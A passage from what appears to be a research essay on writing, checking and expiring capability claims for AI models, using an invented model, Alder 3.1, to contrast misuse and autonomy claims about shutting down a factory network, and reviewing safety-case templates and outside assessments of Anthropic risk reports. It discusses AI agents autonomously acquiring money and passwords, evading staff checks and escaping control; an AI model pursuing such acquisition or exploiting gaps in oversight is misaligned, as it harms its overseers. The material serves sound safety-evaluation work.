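The reply is that the evaluator can model acquisition inside the scenario. Let *R*₀ be the endowment *E*, and let *R*ᵢ be what the system holds after step *i*. Then

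*R*ᵢ₊₁ = *R*ᵢ + (resources gained in the next step) − (resources spent in the next step).

The gains now depend on the model, and the evaluator has to estimate them from tests. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) uses a rule of the same form, in which each agent starts with an endowment and its actions produce and consume resources.

*Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2015) gives a method for working out what agents can achieve under such a rule. In the paper's example, an agent needs five units of one resource for its final action. An earlier action gives it two of those units in exchange for one unit of a second resource, so it can start with three units of the first resource and one of the second. If another agent can turn a unit of the first resource back into a unit of the second, the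 pair can start with only one unit of the second resource. They repeat the exchange, gaining one unit of the first resource each time, until they have five.

Agents in this logic can never spend more than they hold, even if they would earn it back later. The same restriction applies to the large model that needs 160 processors before it can do any paid work.

Alechina and colleagues prove that a computer can always determine whether the agents can reach their goal, but the memory required can grow at least exponentially with the size of the problem. Their method also treats a resource as unlimited once it finds a cycle that increases the resource without using up any other. In practice, the time available, the chance of detection and the supply of easy targets limit such gains, so an autonomy claim has to include these limits.

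The logic also assumes a complete list of actions and the resources each one uses, which nobody has for a system acting freely on the internet. It lets every agent wait without using any resources, whereas a system on rented machines pays for every idle hour.

So the reply answers the objection to the definition, but it doesn't make acquisition any easier to measure. A shared definition still seems better than separate ones because it covers the mixed cases and makes a missing resource easier to spot. It needs one firm rule that resources the system acquires never go into *E*. The amount the system can acquire is a finding about the model, and testers have to measure it again for the successor.

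## Writing the claim, checking it and knowing when it expires

A finished capability claim puts the terms of the shared definition in writing. It needs nine entries: the result, the model version, the threat model, each resource with its supplier and amount, the time allowed, the success probability, the supporting tests, the margin, and the events that would make the claim out of date.

### One model, two claims

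Alder 3.1 is an invented model. Its developer has published the weights and also uses Alder as an agent inside the company. The developer wants to claim that Alder can't shut down a well-defended factory's computer network.

| Entry | Misuse claim | Autonomy claim |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Shutting down the network | The same |
| Model version | Alder 3.1, with its refusals trained away | The same |
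| Threat model | Five criminals with ordinary hacking skills direct the model | Agents inside the developer's company choose every step |
| Resources and suppliers | Malicious user: 102,000 dollars of computing, two engineers who can fine-tune models, standard hacking tools. Developer, for other work: the published weights | Developer, for other work: jobs on 1,000 processors, which staff check every three days; internet access; shared code; no money. System, by acquisition: up to 20,000 dollars and two employees' passwords, estimated from separate tests |
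| Time | Four months | 26 weeks |
| Success probability | Below 5%, with up to three tries at the factory | Below 5%, with one try |
| Tests | Fine-tuning, then 180 attempts on a simulated network, with no successes | 60 attempts on the same network, starting with everything listed, with no successes |
| Margin | Testers used four times the computing and four times as many fine-tuning experiments | Testers used four times the processor time and four times the acquired money |
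| Events that end the claim | Two years pass, a tool lets each engineer run over four times as many experiments, or somebody posts a fine-tuned version that gets further | 26 weeks pass, the agents gain money or a new permission, the checks become less frequent, or a new version replaces this one |

The agents start with no money, but their processors deliver 72,000 GPU-hours in three days. At $3 an hour, that is worth $216,000, more than twice what the criminals can spend on computing.

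The number of tests follows from the probability. If *n* independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the chance of success in one attempt is below

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

After 60 failures, the upper limit on the chance of success per try is 4.9%, just low enough for the autonomy claim. The criminals get three tries, so the developer needs a lower limit for each one. After 180 failures the limit is 1.65%, which puts the chance of at least one success in three tries at 4.9% or less. Both calculations assume that the simulated network is as hard to attack as the real one.

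The autonomy claim also assumes that a failed attack would alert the staff, who would then stop the agents. If the agents could try ten times unnoticed, the same 60 failures would only show that their chance of succeeding was below 39%. The developer therefore needs evidence for the "one try" entry, such as records of how quickly staff noticed failed intrusions in exercises.

### What the published templates contain

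A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2024, *Safety case template for frontier AI* gave developers a template for a cyberattack safety case based on a model's lack of capability. It starts from the claim that the cyber risk is acceptable and breaks this down into threat models, then test tasks, then results. In the main example, the model must not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice". Testers have to measure how well both groups do on the tasks without the model, so they know what each score means.

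The template deals with resources mainly through elicitation. Limited effort may be enough for an unsophisticated actor, but for the most capable actors, testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and training until no known method would predictably add much. The main text doesn't specify an amount of money or number of hours for any actor, so two developers could follow it with very different budgets.

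The template does discuss one resource that testers may be unable to match. A state might have a private database of software weaknesses and use it to fine-tune a model better than the testers could. The template's remedy is a conservative threshold, which treats the model as dangerous at a lower score. This is also a margin, but readers can't convert it into money without knowing how the score rises with spending. The Alder claims express their margin as a multiple of the budget so that readers can compare it with falling prices.

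The template defines inability as holding "even absent any safeguards". Alder's misuse claim meets this definition because the testers removed the model's refusals. The autonomy claim doesn't fully meet it because it relies on staff to stop unapproved jobs within three days. Under the template, that part is a control argument, meaning one that depends on existing safeguards. The developer could repeat the trials without the three-day limit. If Alder still failed, its inability would not depend on how carefully the staff checked.

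The template treats claims as either true or false and suggests adding probabilities in later work. It also leaves AI systems acting autonomously to later research because their abilities were still speculative in 2024. Since the break-ins of 2026, developers can no longer omit the autonomy claim for that reason. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, also from 2024, sketches an inability argument in which the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. This wording covers a system that is willing to cause harm, but the argument still needs a list of the resources the system could use to try.

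Later documents fill in some of the missing entries. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, includes a danger level for cyberattacks with both a probability and a cost. A model reaches it if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, and if the attacks cost about as much as hiring human experts to do them, or less.

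That works as a warning level, but staying below it would be weak evidence that a model lacks the capability. A model that succeeded 40% of the time would fall below it and still be very useful to a criminal who could try again. A rich criminal might also pay far more than an expert's wages for a successful attack.

Developers have also begun to combine inability with other arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its assessment of misalignment with eight main claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is close to an inability claim. Others concern the models' goals and whether the company's safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm. Readers of such a report need to know how much of the conclusion would still hold if the inability claim were false.

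### Faults a reviewer should look for

Most of these faults are visible in the claim itself or in a document that the reviewer can request.

| Fault | How it shows | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed supplier | An entry such as "cloud account: available" | Who opened the account, and who pays for it |
| A tester's budget passed off as the adversary's | The adversary has exactly the staff, time and computing that the test team had | Evidence about the adversary, dated before the test |
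| An endowment of zero for a system with company-wide access | The entry is "none", or lists only money | The permissions on every account the agents use |
| A seed-money case in neither claim | The misuse claim requires a person to direct the model, and the autonomy claim covers only the developer's agents | A claim for a system that somebody funds and then leaves alone |
| A score still rising at the limit | The developer reports only one budget, or the score rose between the last two | The score at half the limit |
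| Access that differs from the description | The test description says "offline", with no record of a check | Network logs from the test |

The Alder claims have the seed-money fault. Somebody could download the model, run it on a rented machine, give it 50,000 dollars and leave it running unsupervised. No criminal would be directing it, and it wouldn't be one of the company's agents, so neither claim would apply. The developer needs a third claim that lists the 50,000 dollars under "malicious user" and allows the model to acquire more resources itself. Because the weights are public, this case is as realistic as the other two.

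A small test budget is acceptable if the developer reports it honestly. The claim "Alder failed when three engineers worked on it for a month" may be true and useful, but "A criminal group could not do this with Alder" needs evidence that criminal groups have no more than three engineers and a month.

A team that thinks of autonomy as escape can easily make the mistake of setting the endowment to zero. It tests a copy of the model on an unfamiliar machine, with no money and no one to help it. But Alder's agents could start a job on the company's processors without any of the skills this test measures. If the developer tested only the escaped copy, a reviewer should reject the claim about the company's agents, however well the test was run.

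A careful list can still be wrong about access, as it was in the four Claude incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that one outside partner had built all four evaluations. The company's first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed a set that staff found only in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. If a reviewer finds one test with the wrong access, it makes sense to check every other test from the same supplier.

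If a model fails a task despite unplanned access, such as an internet connection it wasn't supposed to have, the failure is slightly stronger evidence that it can't do the task. But the testers can't count that access as a resource the model obtained itself.

### What outsiders have been able to check

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had disclosed about elicitation for one model each. It found some information for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but listed Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as "Not Mentioned". Those five companies may have done elicitation, but outsiders couldn't use their results to support an inability claim.

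OpenAI reported results from 12 attempts at hacking challenges for GPT-5, Google DeepMind made 10 to 50 attempts in cybersecurity tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic used five attempts in some biology tests. If a model fails a single task every time, the formula above puts the upper limit on its chance of success at 45% after five attempts, 22% after 12 and 6% after 50. A developer can get a lower limit by combining many similar tasks, but five failures at the one task that matters are very little evidence that the model can't do it.

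Google DeepMind also reported that its tests of machine-learning research used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both come to about 32 hours, so a reader can compare two ways of dividing the same budget. OpenAI reported using custom training, scaffolding and prompting where relevant, but did not specify which tests used which technique. The comparison gives no figures for money, GPU-hours or staff time for any of the eight companies. These disclosures cover 2025 models, and the companies may publish more now.

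Outside assessors can see more than the public, but the developer partly sets the terms. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their own review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

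Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

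So Jurkovic and colleagues accepted the conclusion largely because of what the models could not yet do. That reason will weaken as the models improve, even if nothing else at the company changes. For a claim like Alder's, which depends on staff checks, a reader who saw only the public evidence might overestimate the chance of detection and accept a probability that the private evidence would not support.

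Giving a reviewer more access does not always give the public more evidence. Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A reviewer of a capability claim could do the same for each entry, for example by confirming that the number of processors is correct without publishing it.

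Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, doubts that checking claims should be the priority. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that outsiders should focus on producing and publishing more evidence. Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because AI might suddenly start improving itself much faster.

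A standard form would not remove that uncertainty. If nobody knows how much money Alder could obtain, writing "20,000 dollars" makes a guess look like a measurement. But if the developer marks the entry "assumed", the form would at least show where the guess is. Other researchers could then test that number, and they would know which claims to withdraw if it proved wrong.

### When a claim expires

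*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper that applies the methods of older safety-critical industries to AI, describes a safety case as a document that lasts from the start of a system's development until its decommissioning. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. A nuclear operator can shut down a reactor when the argument for its safety no longer holds. Alder's developer can switch off its own agents but can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

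Cheaper computing and better training methods weaken a claim gradually. Suppose a claim covers users with up to $50,000, and the model could produce a harmful result after a $200,000 training run. The claim then has a fourfold margin. If the cost of the run halves every year, it falls to $100,000 after one year and $50,000 after two. The claim expires at that point because users it covers can afford the run.

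Moderate improvements in methods and prices can together halve the cost of the run in a year. The run takes about 67,000 GPU-hours at 3 dollars each, or roughly 200,000 dollars. If better methods cut the hours by 29% in a year and the price per hour also falls by 29%, the run takes about 47,000 hours at 2.12 dollars each, or roughly 100,000 dollars. A developer that tracked only the price per GPU-hour would expect the margin to last about four years instead of two.

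If the cost keeps falling at the same rate,

lifetime of the claim = halving time × log₂(margin).

| Margin | Cost halves every 12 months | Cost halves every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 12 months | 4 months |
| Fourfold | 24 months | 8 months |
| Tenfold | 40 months | 13 months |

Each doubling of the margin extends the period by only one halving time. Since nobody knows the future rate, the developer should set the expiry date using the fastest plausible one. The developer should also retest well before the expiry date, because the margin will be gone when that date arrives.

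An autonomy claim can expire sooner because the system's resources may grow while the cost falls. Suppose a system can obtain 50,000 dollars by itself, and a new version released a year later can obtain 100,000. By then the cost of the run has fallen to 100,000 dollars, so the new version can pay for it a year earlier than the first calculation predicted.

New access can make a claim false within a day. If the developer gives Alder's agents a company credit card, "no money" becomes false as soon as the card works. A customer may also give a deployed agent new access by connecting it to another program, without the developer knowing. A claim about customers' deployments should therefore state the most access it covers, so that customers can tell when an agent's access exceeds that limit.

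If another company released a model that could help the criminals fine-tune Alder successfully, the misuse claim would be false, because their budget includes everything they can use. If the new model could shut down the factory without Alder, the claim about Alder might still be true, but it would no longer be much use for judging the danger to the factory.

Sometimes a developer wants one claim to cover several models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an argument about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 that Anthropic also applied to future models within a specified scope. Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research, which METR (2026) reviewed, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model. Extending a claim to weaker models saves testing, but a model that is weaker overall may still be better at the task the claim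 covers. The developer should at least rerun that task's tests on the weaker model.

A claim should end with an event that is easy to recognise, such as a change to an agent's permissions, which has a date and a log entry. It can be harder to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a claim ended when a model crossed such a threshold, people could disagree for months about whether the claim was still valid.

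Tests may also become less able to show that a claim has expired. Drawing on METR's tests of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Anthropic lists as a limitation in its August report that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. A claim should therefore end when a new version of the system replaces the old one, even if the calculated margin has months left.

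For published weights, the margin has to last as long as people are likely to use the model. If that is five years and the cost of the run halves every year, a claim about users with 50,000 dollars needs a 32-fold margin. The developer would have to show that the model still fails after 1.6 million dollars of training.
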